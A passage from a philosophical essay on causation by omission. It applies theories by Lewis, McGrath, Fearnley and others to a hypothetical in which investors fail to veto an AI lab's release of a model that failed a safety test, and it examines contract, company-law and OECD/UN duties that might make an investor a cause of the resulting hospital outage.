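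Lewis also allows one thing to be more of a cause than another. In his 2000 paper, he replaces simple but-for dependence with "influence". One event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second does. The more such changes there are and the more they matter, the greater the influence. Ash could have vetoed the release for a week, a month or until the model passed its test, and Eden could have paid for a delay of any of these lengths, so Lewis's idea gives us little reason to call Ash more of a cause than Eden.

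### What follows for Ash and Eden

Neither Ash nor Eden caused the outage if omissions never cause anything, but both did if every omission that passes the but-for test is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, give the example of a homeowner who goes on vacation in hot, dry weather. Her neighbor doesn't water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or the neighbor had watered them, so the but-for test counts both the weather and the neighbor's omission as causes. Beebee and Moore count only the weather. In our case, they could count the lab's release as a cause and exclude Ash's and Eden's omissions, whereas Lewis would include all three.

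So on either view, Ash and Eden can differ only in duty or blame, which depends on facts such as what Ash had agreed to and whether it knew about the failed test.

The choice does affect what we have to believe about responsibility. Many people assume that nobody can be responsible for a harm they didn't cause. Someone who denies causation by omission must either give up this assumption or conclude that Ash is not responsible for the outage, though Ash might still be responsible for breaking a promise. Carolina Sartorio has argued against the assumption on other grounds, using cases in which several people fail to act. Someone who agrees with Lewis can keep the assumption, but it will rule out very few people who could have helped.

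A reader who only wants to judge Ash's conduct could stop here without deciding whether inaction can be a cause. On either view, it may be true that Ash could have prevented the outage and had a duty to do so, which is the main reason for blaming Ash. The reader would still need to find out which duties Ash had.

Stopping here also makes sense for anyone who thinks human rules can't affect what causes what. Beebee considers a drug company that fails to warn of a side effect. Suppose its silence counts as a cause only if the company should have foreseen the danger. Two people with different standards of foresight could then agree about everything that physically happened and still disagree about what caused the injuries. The same would be true of two people who disagreed about how closely Ash should have studied the lab's tests.

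Other readers will think that people's judgments about Barry and Carlos are right, and that a theory of causation should fit them. These readers have reason to look for a rule that counts Ash's omission as a cause but not Eden's, even if the rule has to mention duties. So does anyone who believes that responsibility requires causation but doesn't want to hold every rich stranger responsible.

Even someone who agrees with Lewis would find such a rule useful, because he still has to say which omissions people will call causes. McGrath offers her rule about what is normal as an account of causation by omission, but she points out that it might instead describe only when it is appropriate to call an omission a cause. She grants that the difference might seem small, and that the second reading might seem worth accepting to keep norms out of the theory of causation. But she replies that the theories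 that leave norms out are still far from settled, and that they may not succeed even for causes other than omissions.

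## Choose a rule that separates the investor from the bystander

Both Ash and Eden could have stopped the release, so a rule that separates them must rely on some other difference. McGrath tests four rules on the case of Alice's plant, each of which adds a condition to the but-for test. She sets aside cases with a backup cause, such as a neighbor who hates the plant and would have poured acid on it if Barry had watered it, because these cases are a problem for theories of causation in general.

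McGrath uses the term "would-be preventer" for a kind of act that would have prevented the harm if someone had done it. Ash using its veto and Eden paying the lab to wait are both would-be preventers of the outage. Neither act was done, and we want to know which omission was a cause of the outage.

### Which act came closest to happening

Under McGrath's first rule, the cause of a harm is the failure to do whichever preventive act came closest to happening. Philosophers state this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is close to ours if little would have to change to produce it. The rule is then that an omission causes a harm if and only if both occur and, in the closest world where something prevents the harm, the omitted act prevents it.

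In other words, who would have prevented the harm if anyone had? For the plant, it would have been Barry, not Carlos. For the release, it would presumably have been Ash, who only had to send a letter, whereas Eden would have had to learn about the failed test, contact the lab and agree on a price.

Under this rule, if Barry and Amanda both promised to water the plant and Barry was slightly more likely to remember, only his omission would count as a cause. We can fix this with a small change by asking whether the omitted act prevents the harm in one of the closest worlds.

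The rule has a more serious problem with liars. Larry promises to water people's plants because he wants the plants to die. If anything had saved Alice's plant, it would have been her neighbor Andrew, who nearly walked past her window and would have broken in to water it if he had seen it drooping. So the rule clears Larry, although his not watering the plant surely caused its death. It would also clear Ash if Ash never meant to use its veto, since the closest world without the outage might then be one where an engineer complained to a journalist, or where Eden happened to read about the test and made an offer. Ash would therefore have a better excuse the less it cared about safety.

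The rule also counts omissions that don't seem to be causes. Suppose Alice meant to ask Andrew to water her plant while she was on vacation, but forgot to call him. Andrew is completely reliable, so in the closest world where the plant survives, she calls and he waters it. The rule therefore counts his failure to water it as a cause of the plant's death, even though nobody asked him to water it. Similarly, if the lab's chief executive almost asked Eden to pay for a delay, and Eden would have agreed, the rule would count Eden's not paying as a cause of the outage.

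Bernstein, in *Omissions as Possibilities*, makes closeness part of what an omission is. On her account, an omission consists of something that actually happened, something that could have happened instead, and a relation of similarity between the two. For example, an airline technician has a snack when he should be checking a plane, and the plane crashes. He could easily have been doing the safety check instead. For Barack Obama to have checked the plane, he would have had to know that it needed checking, know how to do it and be at the airport.

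Bernstein calls the technician's omission "causally salient", which is a matter of degree. She doesn't say that it literally caused the crash. If an aviation hobbyist was standing near the plane and knew how to check it, his checking it was a closer possibility than Obama checking it, but her account doesn't settle whether the hobbyist's omission counts. Eden would be in a similar position to the hobbyist if it had read the test report and was already talking to the lab.

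One worry is that bad character makes good behavior a remote possibility. Bernstein imagines a bystander who knows how to save a choking man but lets him die out of racism. A world where he helps is further from ours than one where a merely careless bystander helps, yet he is no less responsible. She replies that in an emergency we should consider only what someone is able to do at that moment and ignore their dispositions. Where there is no emergency, as with a drug company that habitually skips trials, she points to the company's earlier failure to correct the habit. But that failure is also an omission, so if Ash was never close to changing its ways, its failure to change won't count as a cause either unless we ignore its character here too.

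Closeness also can't separate two people who were equally able to help. Suppose one neighbor promises to water a plant and doesn't, while another, who promised nothing, walks past it every day and sees it wilting. Bernstein holds that watering the plant was an equally close possibility for both, and that the promise affects their moral responsibility instead. She thinks even this difference can disappear in urgent cases. If a patient dies while the surgeon on call stands idle and an off-duty surgeon in the same room looks at Facebook, both are responsible. By the same reasoning, an Eden that knew what was about to happen to the hospital and could easily have stopped it might be as responsible as Ash. But this concerns blame, and we still have no rule about causes that separates a well-placed stranger from an investor.

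In *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, Fearnley (2023) instead argues that a party is causally responsible if the harm depends on its omission and the connection is stable. To test stability, we keep the omission fixed, vary the other circumstances within reason, and see how often the harm still happens. In her example, Susan drives toward a pedestrian, Megan, and deliberately doesn't turn the wheel. Ali, in the back seat with his view blocked, doesn't turn it either. Megan would have lived if either had turned it. She dies in most similar situations where Susan doesn't turn the wheel, but survives in many where Ali doesn't, because Susan steers away.

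This seems to give the right answer for Ash and Eden without mentioning contracts. If Ash stays silent, the outage follows in most nearby worlds, since all seven directors favored the release. If Eden doesn't pay, the outage still doesn't happen in the worlds where Ash uses its veto.

However, this works only if Ash uses its veto in many of those worlds. Fearnley assumes that Susan would usually steer away, which is reasonable for a driver. If Ash would never use the veto, the outage follows about as reliably when Eden doesn't pay as when Ash stays silent, so the test no longer separates them. The liar is a problem for this rule too. If Larry, the liar, is the only person who has promised to water a plant, it will die in most worlds where Carlos doesn't water it.

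### Duty and expectation

McGrath next tries a rule about duty, because Larry ought to have watered the plant and Andrew had no obligation to. Under this rule, an omission causes a harm if and only if the omission and the harm both occur, the omitted act would have prevented the harm, and the party morally ought to have prevented it. The rule correctly counts Larry, but not Andrew, as a cause. If Ash had promised the public to block any model that failed its safety test, the rule would also count Ash as a cause, whatever Ash secretly intended.

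But the rule is too narrow. Kathy arrives late because her alarm clock didn't ring, and clocks have no moral duties. Similarly, if a program that should have blocked the release automatically never ran, it would be natural to cite that as a cause of the outage, although the program had no moral duties either. The rule also fails for some omissions by people. Mr. Big boards his plane partly because a hit man didn't shoot him, but the hit man had no moral duty to stop him from boarding.

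McGrath's third rule replaces duty with expectation. The omission and the harm must both occur, the omitted act must be one that would have prevented the harm, and it must have been reasonable to expect that it would. The rule covers both clocks and people, since we expect clocks to ring and people to keep promises. The expectation is idealized, so nobody has to actually hold it. A lack of rain could kill plants even if nobody existed to expect rain.

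Larry can defeat this rule with misleading evidence. After promising to water the plant, he makes it look as though Iris, who knows nothing about it, will do so. It is then more reasonable to expect Iris to water the plant than Larry, yet Larry's omission is a cause and hers is not. Under this rule, Ash could likewise shift the cause of the outage to Eden by spreading a convincing rumor that Eden was about to buy a delay. Even without a rumor, an investor known to approve everything would not count as a cause, because nobody would reasonably expect it to object. McGrath points out that reasonable expectations depend on the evidence available at the time, but causation does not.

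### The normal way to prevent the harm

McGrath's final rule relies on what is normal, by which she means what is supposed to happen. People are supposed to keep promises, alarm clocks to ring at the set time, hearts to pump blood and rain to come in April. These standards may come from a human practice, a design, biology or a regular pattern. She compares being normal with being correct, since chess moves and ways of beating eggs can both be correct, but by different standards.

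McGrath allows both statistical norms, set by what usually happens, and prescriptive norms, set by what ought to happen according to, for instance, law, a promise, a role or morality. Something can be normal in her sense without being usual. It is normal for a tadpole to grow into a frog, though most get eaten first. But a habit can also set a standard, as in the case of Alan, who hikes to a nearby forest every week to water a plant he likes. One dry week he forgets, and the plant dies. His omission was a cause of its death, though he had never promised anyone to look after it.

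Standards can conflict. Lobsters belong at the bottom of the ocean by the standards of biology, but in the tank by those of a fish shop. McGrath therefore says that things are normal or abnormal only relative to a standard. Her rule requires the omitted act to be normal by at least one standard that is actually in force. Larry's past behavior makes it normal for him to break his promise, but his omission is still a cause because the practice of promising makes it normal for him to keep it.

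Under the first version of the rule, an omission causes a harm if and only if the omission and the harm both occur and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of the harm. An act is a normal would-be preventer if, had something prevented the harm, it would have been normal, by some standard in force, for that act to be what prevented it.

Suppose Ash had agreed with the lab to block any model that failed its safety test. The veto would then have been the normal way to stop the release. Ash's intentions and any rumors it spread don't matter. No comparable standard applied to Eden, even if it was about to make an offer.

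Birch didn't pay for a delay, and nobody warned the hospital. The rule also excludes these omissions as causes, unless some standard made paying or warning the normal thing for that party to do. But the rule can't make an omission a cause if the omitted act would have been ineffective, for example if Dale's vote would not have stopped the release.

McGrath revised this first version to handle a case in which a bug feeds on Alice's plant and dies when the plant dies. Barry's promise was about the plant, so no standard seems to make watering it the normal way to save the bug. The first version therefore implies that Barry's omission caused the plant's death but not the bug's, even though the plant's death led to the bug's. On the second version, an omission causes a harm if and only if both occur and the omitted act is a normal would-be preventer of the harm or of some other event that caused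 the harm.

The change matters because investors' agreements rarely mention the eventual victims. Under the first version, Ash could argue that its agreement was about releasing models and had nothing to do with keeping hospitals running. Under the second, Ash's inaction counts as a cause because the veto was the normal way to stop the release, and the release caused the outage.

Fearnley objects that McGrath's rule leaves out some omissions that deserve credit. Suppose a president's advisers strongly urge her to launch a nuclear attack on another country. She refuses, and its 50 million residents remain unharmed. Her refusal seems to be a cause of their safety, but a nuclear attack isn't a normal way to prevent people from staying safe. McGrath could perhaps reply that the advisers' war plan set a standard by which the attack was normal. Her rule doesn't require standards to be good, and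 the hit man's omission presumably counts because hit men are supposed to shoot their targets.

But this reply is open to Fearnley's other objection, which is about bad standards. Tamsin and Bill live together in a society that expects women to do the housework. A dinner guest remarks on the dust, and they both feel ashamed. On McGrath's rule, Tamsin's not dusting caused their shame and Bill's did not. Anyone who rejects this result will want to limit which standards the rule can use, and will have to do the same for investors.

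### Why norms belong in causal judgments

So far, the case for using norms is that they give the verdicts most people find right. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, offer a reason why a concept of cause should work this way, based on what we need the concept for. If we know how the outage depended on everyone's choices, we don't need to call anything a cause to predict what would have happened if Ash had used its veto, Eden had paid or the hospital had disconnected its computers. We need the concept to pick out, from all the changes that would have made a difference, those worth making.

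A student fails a test she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before. She might also have avoided the bad grade if a lion had eaten her teacher, but she can learn nothing useful from that. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that when something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place. If the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal event a cause. People seldom imagine replacing a normal event with an abnormal one, so they are less likely to call a normal event a cause.

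This habit is useful for slightly different reasons depending on the norm. With statistical norms, it leads us to solutions that will work again. If a reviewer rejects a philosophy paper for using the word "and" too often, the author could remove the word or look for another reviewer. Looking for another reviewer is better, because few reviewers object to "and". With moral norms, it leads us to change what is bad and leave alone what is good. If an office runs out of pens because professors take them against the rules, it is better to stop the professors than to stop the assistants, who are allowed to take them.

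Norms about how a system should work give a further reason. Suppose a machine breaks down because nobody oiled it, and oiling it was Lauren's job, not Jane's. We could make Lauren do her job or have Jane do it for her. But Jane might then neglect her own work, and each would have to keep checking whether the other had oiled the machine. It is safer to make Lauren do her job, which restores the arrangement the factory was designed around.

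The same reasoning applies to Ash if blocking unsafe models was its job. After the outage, the lab and its investors could make sure that whoever holds the veto reads the test results before each release. Relying on strangers like Eden would be much worse, because they would have to monitor every lab, and paying for delays could reward labs for threatening unsafe releases. So we have a practical reason to single out Ash's omission, even before deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

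Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that our way of picking causes generally leads us to good things to change, not that "cause" means "the best thing to change". It can mislead us. If veto holders never did their job, a public fund to pay for delays might prevent more harm than another attempt to reform them, but the lack of a fund still wouldn't be the cause of earlier outages.

Their theory also uses norms differently from McGrath's rule. They think people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into a single judgment of how normal something is, and that possible causes compete to some extent. If investors almost never used their vetoes, Ash's silence would be less abnormal overall, and people might be less inclined to call it a cause. How often investors used their vetoes wouldn't matter under McGrath's rule, as long as Ash's agreement called for a veto.

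### Does the omission itself have to be abnormal?

Under McGrath's rule, an omission causes a result only if the omitted act would have been a normal way to prevent it. People often summarize this as the claim that only abnormal omissions are causes. The two rules usually agree, as they do about Barry and Carlos, but *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen, 2022) shows that they differ, using cases from the workings of revolvers.

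To fire a single-action revolver, the shooter first cocks the hammer by hand. Pulling the trigger then moves the sear, the catch that holds the hammer back, out of the way, as in Schaffer's example. The fact that the sear no longer blocks the hammer seems to be a cause of the shot, because if we don't count it, the chain of causes from the trigger to the shot is incomplete.

But it is normal for the sear not to block the hammer. Guns are usually uncocked, and the sear of an uncocked gun isn't blocking anything. The sear is also supposed to release the hammer once someone pulls the trigger. The simpler claim therefore wrongly implies that the sear's not blocking the hammer didn't cause the shot. McGrath's rule correctly counts this as a cause, because if the cocked gun had not fired, the normal explanation would be that nobody pulled the trigger and the sear kept holding the hammer.

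In a double-action revolver, pulling the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could stop the shot only by malfunctioning, so blocking the hammer is not a normal way for it to prevent the shot. On McGrath's rule, the fact that the sear doesn't block the hammer is therefore not a cause of the shot, even though it plays the same role in firing the gun as it does in the other gun.

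One could reply that a stuck sear is still the most normal way for this gun to fail. Vaassen answers that even if the sear were the gun's most reliable part and every other part failed half the time, we would still say that the sear's release caused the shot. Vaassen allows that someone may find a better version of the rule, or that surveys may show people don't regard such absences as causes. Even then, the rule would leave gaps in some causal chains.

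These problems might also arise for an investor. Suppose a contract requires the lab to notify Ash before each release and then wait ten days. Ash can block the release by objecting during that time, and its silence counts as consent. Ash hasn't promised anyone that it will study the notices. The lab sends a notice, Ash says nothing, and the lab releases the model on the eleventh day.

Ash's silence was normal because investors usually say nothing and the contract lets them consent that way. On the simpler claim, it was therefore not a cause of the outage. McGrath's rule may give the opposite answer. If something had stopped the release, an objection within the ten days would have been the normal way to do it, since that is what the waiting period is for. Ash's silence is like the single-action sear's not blocking the hammer, because it was normal even though an objection would also have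 been a normal way to prevent what followed.

If Ash loses the right to object but the ten-day wait remains, the case resembles Vaassen's double-action revolver. The notice now both starts the wait and ensures that it will end. The wait would continue past the tenth day only if something had gone wrong, so McGrath's rule implies that the end of the wait is not a cause of the release, although the lab couldn't have released the model without it. This is awkward for the rule, but Ash's silence fails the but-for test anyway, because an objection would have had no effect. An investor with a real veto can stop a release without anything malfunctioning. The revolver is therefore a good reason to doubt that McGrath's rule covers every absence, but a weaker reason to doubt what it implies about investors.

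The original ten-day contract makes objecting the normal way to stop a release, but it doesn't say that Ash is supposed to object. If being the normal way is enough, every investor with a veto is a cause of every harmful release it could have blocked, even if it owed nobody anything. That seems too broad. Suppose a neighbor has Alice's spare key but hasn't agreed to water her plant. The neighbor would be the normal person to go in and save it, but most of us would hesitate to say that the neighbor's inaction killed it.

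Requiring a standard that calls for the act itself therefore seems better, and it fits McGrath's explanation of "normal" as what is supposed to happen. On this stricter reading, a bare right to veto does not make Ash a cause. The ten-day contract might still be an exception because Ash's silence there, unlike the neighbor's inaction, gives the lab a permission it did not have before.

### How a contract can affect what caused an outage

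One objection to McGrath's rule is that normality is too varied and vague to explain causation, since it covers promises, clocks, hearts and the weather. McGrath replies that correctness also applies to very different things without being several unrelated ideas. She thinks we can make normality fairly precise by saying which standard we mean, though she only outlines how.

Bebb (2021), in *A New Normal for Accounts of Causation*, argues that McGrath, Hitchcock and Knobe, and others leave a serious gap by explaining causal judgments in terms of what is normal without first analyzing normality. Bebb also discusses Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer's objection that normality is a "free parameter", meaning that a defender of the theory can adjust what counts as normal to get any verdict. We can reduce this risk by naming the standard before we judge the investor and accepting only standards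 that were already in force when the lab made its decision, so that we can't invent a duty for Ash out of anger about the outage.

The other main objection is that causation is part of nature, and nature contains no norms. McGrath agrees that there would be causes and effects without people, but she denies that this rules out norms. Rain would still be supposed to come in April, and late rain could still cause plants to die. She adds that scientists have discovered what is normal in nature, such as the force two bodies exert on each other and the effect of a peacock's tail on potential mates.

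This reply is more convincing about the peacock than about gravity. A peacock's tail can fail to attract a mate, but two bodies can't violate the law of gravity, so it is hard to see how that law is a norm. Even if nature has its own standards, we may still wonder how a human agreement could affect what caused an outage. McGrath accepts that, on her rule, a promise made years ago and miles away can help determine whether an omission caused something. She suggests that people who find this absurd are probably thinking of actions rather than omissions.

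Bebb has a better answer, that norms affect which dependencies between events we call causal, but not the dependencies themselves. A forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen. Forest rangers on Earth, where oxygen is always present, say that lightning caused the fire. Visitors from Venus, where Bebb supposes that lightning is common and oxygen is not, would say that oxygen caused it. The two groups could agree about everything the fire depended on, and each group's answer would help it prevent fires at home. Scientists also select among dependencies, since they usually design an experiment to study one factor while holding the others fixed.

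On this view, Ash's agreement doesn't affect the hospital's computers or what the outage depended on. It only gives us a reason to call Ash's omission, but not Eden's, a cause. Anyone who agrees with Beebee that human rules can't affect what causes what will still reject this view.

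## Settle which duties bind the investor

Under McGrath's rule, Ash's silence was a cause of the outage if any standard in force called for the veto, even if Ash met all the others. The verdict therefore depends largely on the choice of standards, and an investor's lawyers and its critics will propose different ones.

A standard matters here only if the act it required would have prevented the harm. Breaching a duty to vote against the lab therefore can't make Birch or Dale a cause of the outage, though we might criticize them for it. For each standard, we need to know what it required of each party and whether doing that would have kept the hospital's systems running.

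### Contracts and the purpose of a veto

A contract can give an investor a duty as well as a right. Suppose the lab granted Ash its veto because customers wanted an outsider to check safety, and Ash agreed to read every test report and block any model that failed. The contract then required Ash to use the veto, so Ash's silence was a cause of the outage. Suppose instead that Ash asked for the veto because it feared a badly timed release would lower the value of its shares. That contract let Ash protect its own money, which people are generally free to neglect. It didn't require Ash to protect hospitals, so it alone wouldn't make Ash's silence a cause.

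But many investors manage other people's money. If Ash was a fund with a duty to protect its clients' savings, and the release was likely to bring ruinous lawsuits, that duty may also have required Ash to veto the release. McGrath's revised rule would then count Ash's silence as a cause of the outage, even though the duty didn't concern hospitals, just as Barry's promise had nothing to do with the bug. We can accept that Ash was a cause and still think it wronged its clients rather than the hospital.

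Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds its powers for a stated purpose. Anthropic set it up as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, and the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its public mission and the interests of the people it affects. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for its later investors so that the board would hear their perspective. An investor with a right to that kind of seat could say more plausibly than the trustees that nobody had asked it to look after the public.

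If a contract doesn't state the purpose of a veto, its other terms may suggest one. The veto is probably meant for safety if the lab must send the holder its test reports and wait while the holder reads them, but if the lab has to send revenue forecasts instead, it is probably meant to protect the holder's money.

We also need to know to whom the investor owes the duty. If Alice had told Barry not to bother with the plant, his promise would have lapsed, and we would no longer blame him for the plant's death. If Ash owed its duty only to the lab, the lab could also release Ash from it, so the veto would be a poor check on the lab. Trustees are a better check because their duty comes from the trust's purpose, and the company's managers can't simply waive it.

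As far as we know from the example, none of the other four parties had contracted to stop unsafe releases. Cedar's funding agreement might have let it withhold money after a failed test, but unless Cedar had promised to use that right, it was in the same position as a party with a bare veto.

### Company law

Company law mostly imposes duties on directors. Anthropic explains that only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breaching their duties. It concludes that the main ways of holding directors to account all push them to put stockholders' financial interests first.

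Birch's appointee owed the lab duties of care and loyalty, and should have looked at the safety test before voting. But Birch was not a director, and a director must serve the company even when the investor who appointed them wants something else. A breach by the appointee is therefore not automatically a breach by Birch.

Ordinary shareholders can generally vote in their own interest or not vote at all, so Dale breached no duty. Cedar had no vote. Controlling shareholders have more duties. In Delaware, they may not use their control to enrich themselves at the expense of the company and its other shareholders. But a veto over one kind of decision doesn't usually make its holder a controlling shareholder. Even if Ash did control the lab, this duty would mainly limit how Ash used its power and would rarely require Ash to step in. Eden had no position in the company. Company law by itself therefore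 gives no reason to call any of the five a cause.

The result is much the same if the lab is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's business are. In Delaware, directors of such a company balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic says its board can do this when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. But it also says the corporate form doesn't make directors directly accountable to outsiders, so a hospital would have no claim against the board for weighing the hospital's interests badly.

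The hospital can't enforce the duty, but that isn't a serious problem for McGrath's rule, because McGrath accepts standards that nobody enforces, such as the standard that people water their houseplants. The greater difficulty is that a duty to balance interests doesn't settle what the directors should decide. A board that discussed the failed test, judged the risk to be small and approved the release may have done all that the law required. If the board never discussed the test, it probably breached its duty, but we would still have to show that a discussion would have stopped the release. Either way, the duty falls on the directors, not the shareholders.

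### Public promises

Investors can also take on duties by announcing them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports in *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) that over 1,900 signatories of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investors' initiative, said they had specific human rights guidelines. Just under 1,200 had committed to respect for human rights as the main international standards define it. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, suggests in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that AI investors sign public pledges with like-minded investors.

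Barry promised to do a specific thing for a specific plant. Many investors' policies are vaguer. If Ash had announced that it would block any model that failed its safety test, anyone who saw the test report could have deduced that it would block this one. Nobody could have deduced that from an announcement that Ash supported responsible AI. To decide whether a promise is specific enough, we can ask whether an outsider with the relevant facts could have told, on the day of the release, that the investor was breaking it.

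A specific promise of this kind makes Ash's silence a cause, whether or not it was sincere. If Cedar had promised to withhold money from any lab about to release a failed model, its silence was a cause too, provided the lab needed the money. Birch could have promised to vote against the release, and Dale to vote against the directors, but neither vote would have prevented the release. Even Eden could have become a cause by publicly offering to pay any lab to hold back an unsafe model and then not paying.

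It is fair to treat investors who promise something more harshly than those who promise nothing, because other people rely on promises. The hospital may have connected its systems to the model because Ash had said it would screen releases, and other investors may have left the test reports to Ash. Reliance also helps decide whether a promise still counts after an investor withdraws it. If Ash dropped its policy a year before the release and said so, others had time to find a replacement. If Ash dropped it on the morning of the release, they had no time, and we should treat the promise as still in force.

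### The OECD and UN standards

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover investors in the most detail. Both are voluntary, and both distinguish between companies that cause a harm, contribute to it or are directly linked to it through a business relationship.

The OECD illustrates the categories with invented AI companies. One trains a model on its users' private data and lets the data leak in the model's answers, so it causes the harm to their privacy. Another sells a worker-monitoring system to a firm reportedly fined for unlawfully obstructing unions, and the firm uses the system to help decide which organizers to dismiss. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed the system without sufficient safeguards and sold it to a customer with that record. A third company buys medical images from a supplier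 whose workers suffer psychological harm from labeling graphic pictures, and is only directly linked to that harm.

These categories determine what a company should do. A company that causes harm should stop and repair the damage. One that contributes should end its contribution, help repair the damage and use its influence to reduce what remains. A company directly linked to harm should use its influence, which the standards call leverage, to get the other company to prevent or reduce the harm. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more.

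Investors usually belong in the third category. The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* that no link between two organizations is more direct than ownership, even of a minority stake. The UN's human rights office takes a similarly broad view. When campaigners asked about shares that banks hold for clients, the office answered that buying and holding shares creates a business relationship with the company, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*.

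A minority investor is less likely to count as contributing to a harm. The OECD requires a contribution to be substantial, and a small shareholder in a listed company will rarely make one unless it actively steers management toward the harmful conduct. But a company that is only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it. If the buyer of medical images keeps buying and does nothing about the workers, its link may in time become a contribution. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights likewise says that an investor's inaction can help decide whether it is contributing to a harm or only linked to it.

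We shouldn't use these labels to decide causation, because whether an investor "contributes" depends partly on what it failed to do, which is what we are trying to assess. The standards' duty to use leverage is more useful here, because an investor has it before any harm occurs.

This duty supplies what was missing in the case of a bare veto. Ash was linked to the lab through its investment, and a veto is about as much leverage as an investor can have. Under the standards, Ash should have used the veto if it knew about the failed test or would have learned of it through reasonable checks, even if it had originally asked for the veto to protect its money. Cedar should have used its next payment as leverage, and its failure to do so was a cause of the harm if the lab needed the money. Birch and Dale should have raised the failed test with the lab, but this probably wouldn't have changed anything.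 Eden had no business relationship with the lab, so the standards required nothing of it.

The standards thus separate Ash from Eden even without a contract or a promise, but only if a voluntary standard can be in force for an investor that never accepted it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights maintains that the Guiding Principles apply to all investors, whatever their size, structure or type of investment, and the OECD includes venture capital funds among the companies its AI guidance is for. But the UN group regretted that the European Union's 2024 law on corporate due diligence left out financial institutions' downstream activities, which include the companies they finance. And according to Project Liberty Institute, which has consulted more than 200 investment funds and their backers, the OECD and its partners are still considering how to turn their AI principles into practical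 guidance for investors.

We can treat the standards as in force for an investor that has publicly committed to them. If an investor hasn't, the standards still show what governments and the UN expect, but we would want further evidence that investors of its kind generally accept the same expectation. The OECD's committees approved the AI guidance on January 26, 2026, so we would have to judge an earlier release by the older, more general standards.

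### A general duty to prevent catastrophes

Most people think that someone who can prevent a great harm without giving up much should do so, even if they have made no promise. If Ash knew that the release would endanger a hospital, it should have sent the letter that would have stopped the release. This standard could also apply to Birch and Dale, which could not have stopped the release but could have warned the hospital if they knew of the danger.

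But the same duty seems to apply to Eden. McGrath concedes that breaching a moral duty to prevent a harm might be enough to make someone's omission a cause of it. She also describes Jim, who knows that a $40 check to Oxfam would save a child's life and doesn't send one. Many other people could send the same check. If breaching a general duty to prevent terrible harms makes an omission a cause, then the child's death and the outage each have a vast number of causes, and we are back to the problem of profligate causes.

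Eden might reply that it knew nothing about the failed test. Ignorance excuses Eden if the duty is only to respond to known dangers. But someone who believes in a demanding duty to prevent catastrophes may think the very rich should also look for dangers, which Eden didn't do.

A better reply is that the rule, as worded, depends on whose act would have been the normal way to prevent the harm, not just on who ought to have helped. Everyone in a theater should raise the alarm if they see smoke, but the theater relies on its staff and sprinklers to deal with fires. Similarly, a duty that everyone shares doesn't make a stranger's payment the normal way to stop a release.

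This reply doesn't exclude every stranger. McGrath considers Harry, who could catch a stone flying toward Dick but doesn't. If Harry is Dick's bodyguard, his omission is a cause of the injury. She is not convinced that this changes if Harry is a passing stranger, although she says that Vladimir Putin, thousands of miles away, was not a cause. If only Harry can reach the stone, a general duty to help falls on him in particular. Eden would be in Harry's position if it alone had seen the test report and could have stopped the release with a phone call. We should probably accept that Eden would then be a cause. Few strangers are in that position, so accepting this doesn't make everyone else who failed to act a cause.

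We could also ignore general duties when we judge causes and use them only to assign blame. That would let us blame Eden for refusing to help without saying that it caused the outage. But we would have to explain why a duty based on a promise can affect causation while a duty to rescue cannot, since both are moral duties.

### When investors never use their vetoes

Ash might argue that its silence was statistically normal, since investors almost never block releases. On McGrath's rule, this defense fails if any prescriptive norm called for the veto. If the defense worked, investors could avoid being counted as causes by all neglecting the same duty.

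The defense is stronger if investors never use such vetoes for safety and everyone who negotiated Ash's contract knew this, because the contract may then never have given Ash a safety task. Common practice is good evidence of what people meant by an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence if the contract plainly says that Ash must block failed models, or if Ash promised the public that it would. We therefore have to find out whether investors were neglecting a duty or never had one.

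An investor's habits can also make its inaction a cause of harm. In McGrath's example, Larry always lies about his age but tells the truth on one birthday, so Harry puts a forty-first candle on the cake. Larry's failure to lie was a cause of the extra candle because his habit made lying normal for him. By this reasoning, a fund that had checked every test report for five years and then missed the last one would be a cause of the outage, while a fund that had never checked any would not.

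That seems unfair to the careful fund, but less so if others relied on its habit. For example, the lab might have dismissed its own second reviewer because the fund always caught mistakes. If nobody knew about the fund's checks, there is little reason to hold its past diligence against it. We could therefore count an investor's habit as a standard only if other people had come to depend on it. This is narrower than McGrath's rule, under which Alan's private habit of watering a plant in the forest is enough to set a standard.

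Prescriptive norms can also conflict with each other. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights counted 14 American states with rules or policies in favor of using environmental, social and governance criteria in investment and 24 with rules or policies against it, as of April 2024. It warned that the same investor might have to consider certain criteria in one part of the country and ignore them in another. For example, an investor might have pledged to block unsafe models while a state's rules required it to consider only financial returns. Under McGrath's rule, the pledge is enough to make the investor's silence a cause. The state's rules would matter when assigning blame, since it is hard to blame an investor for obeying the law. But an unsafe release may also threaten financial returns, in which case the pledge and the state's rules would require the same act.

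### Avoiding duties by refusing control

If only investors with a defined role can be causes of harm, an investor can protect itself by avoiding such roles. Cedar holds a large stake but took non-voting shares, so it has no votes or veto that it could misuse or neglect. It could profit from a reckless lab and then say that others were responsible for stopping it.

Not every large investor has a duty to demand control. There can be good reasons to keep control from an investor, for example if it is also the lab's main supplier or competitor. An investor with a veto might also use it to speed up risky releases by trading its consent for other concessions.

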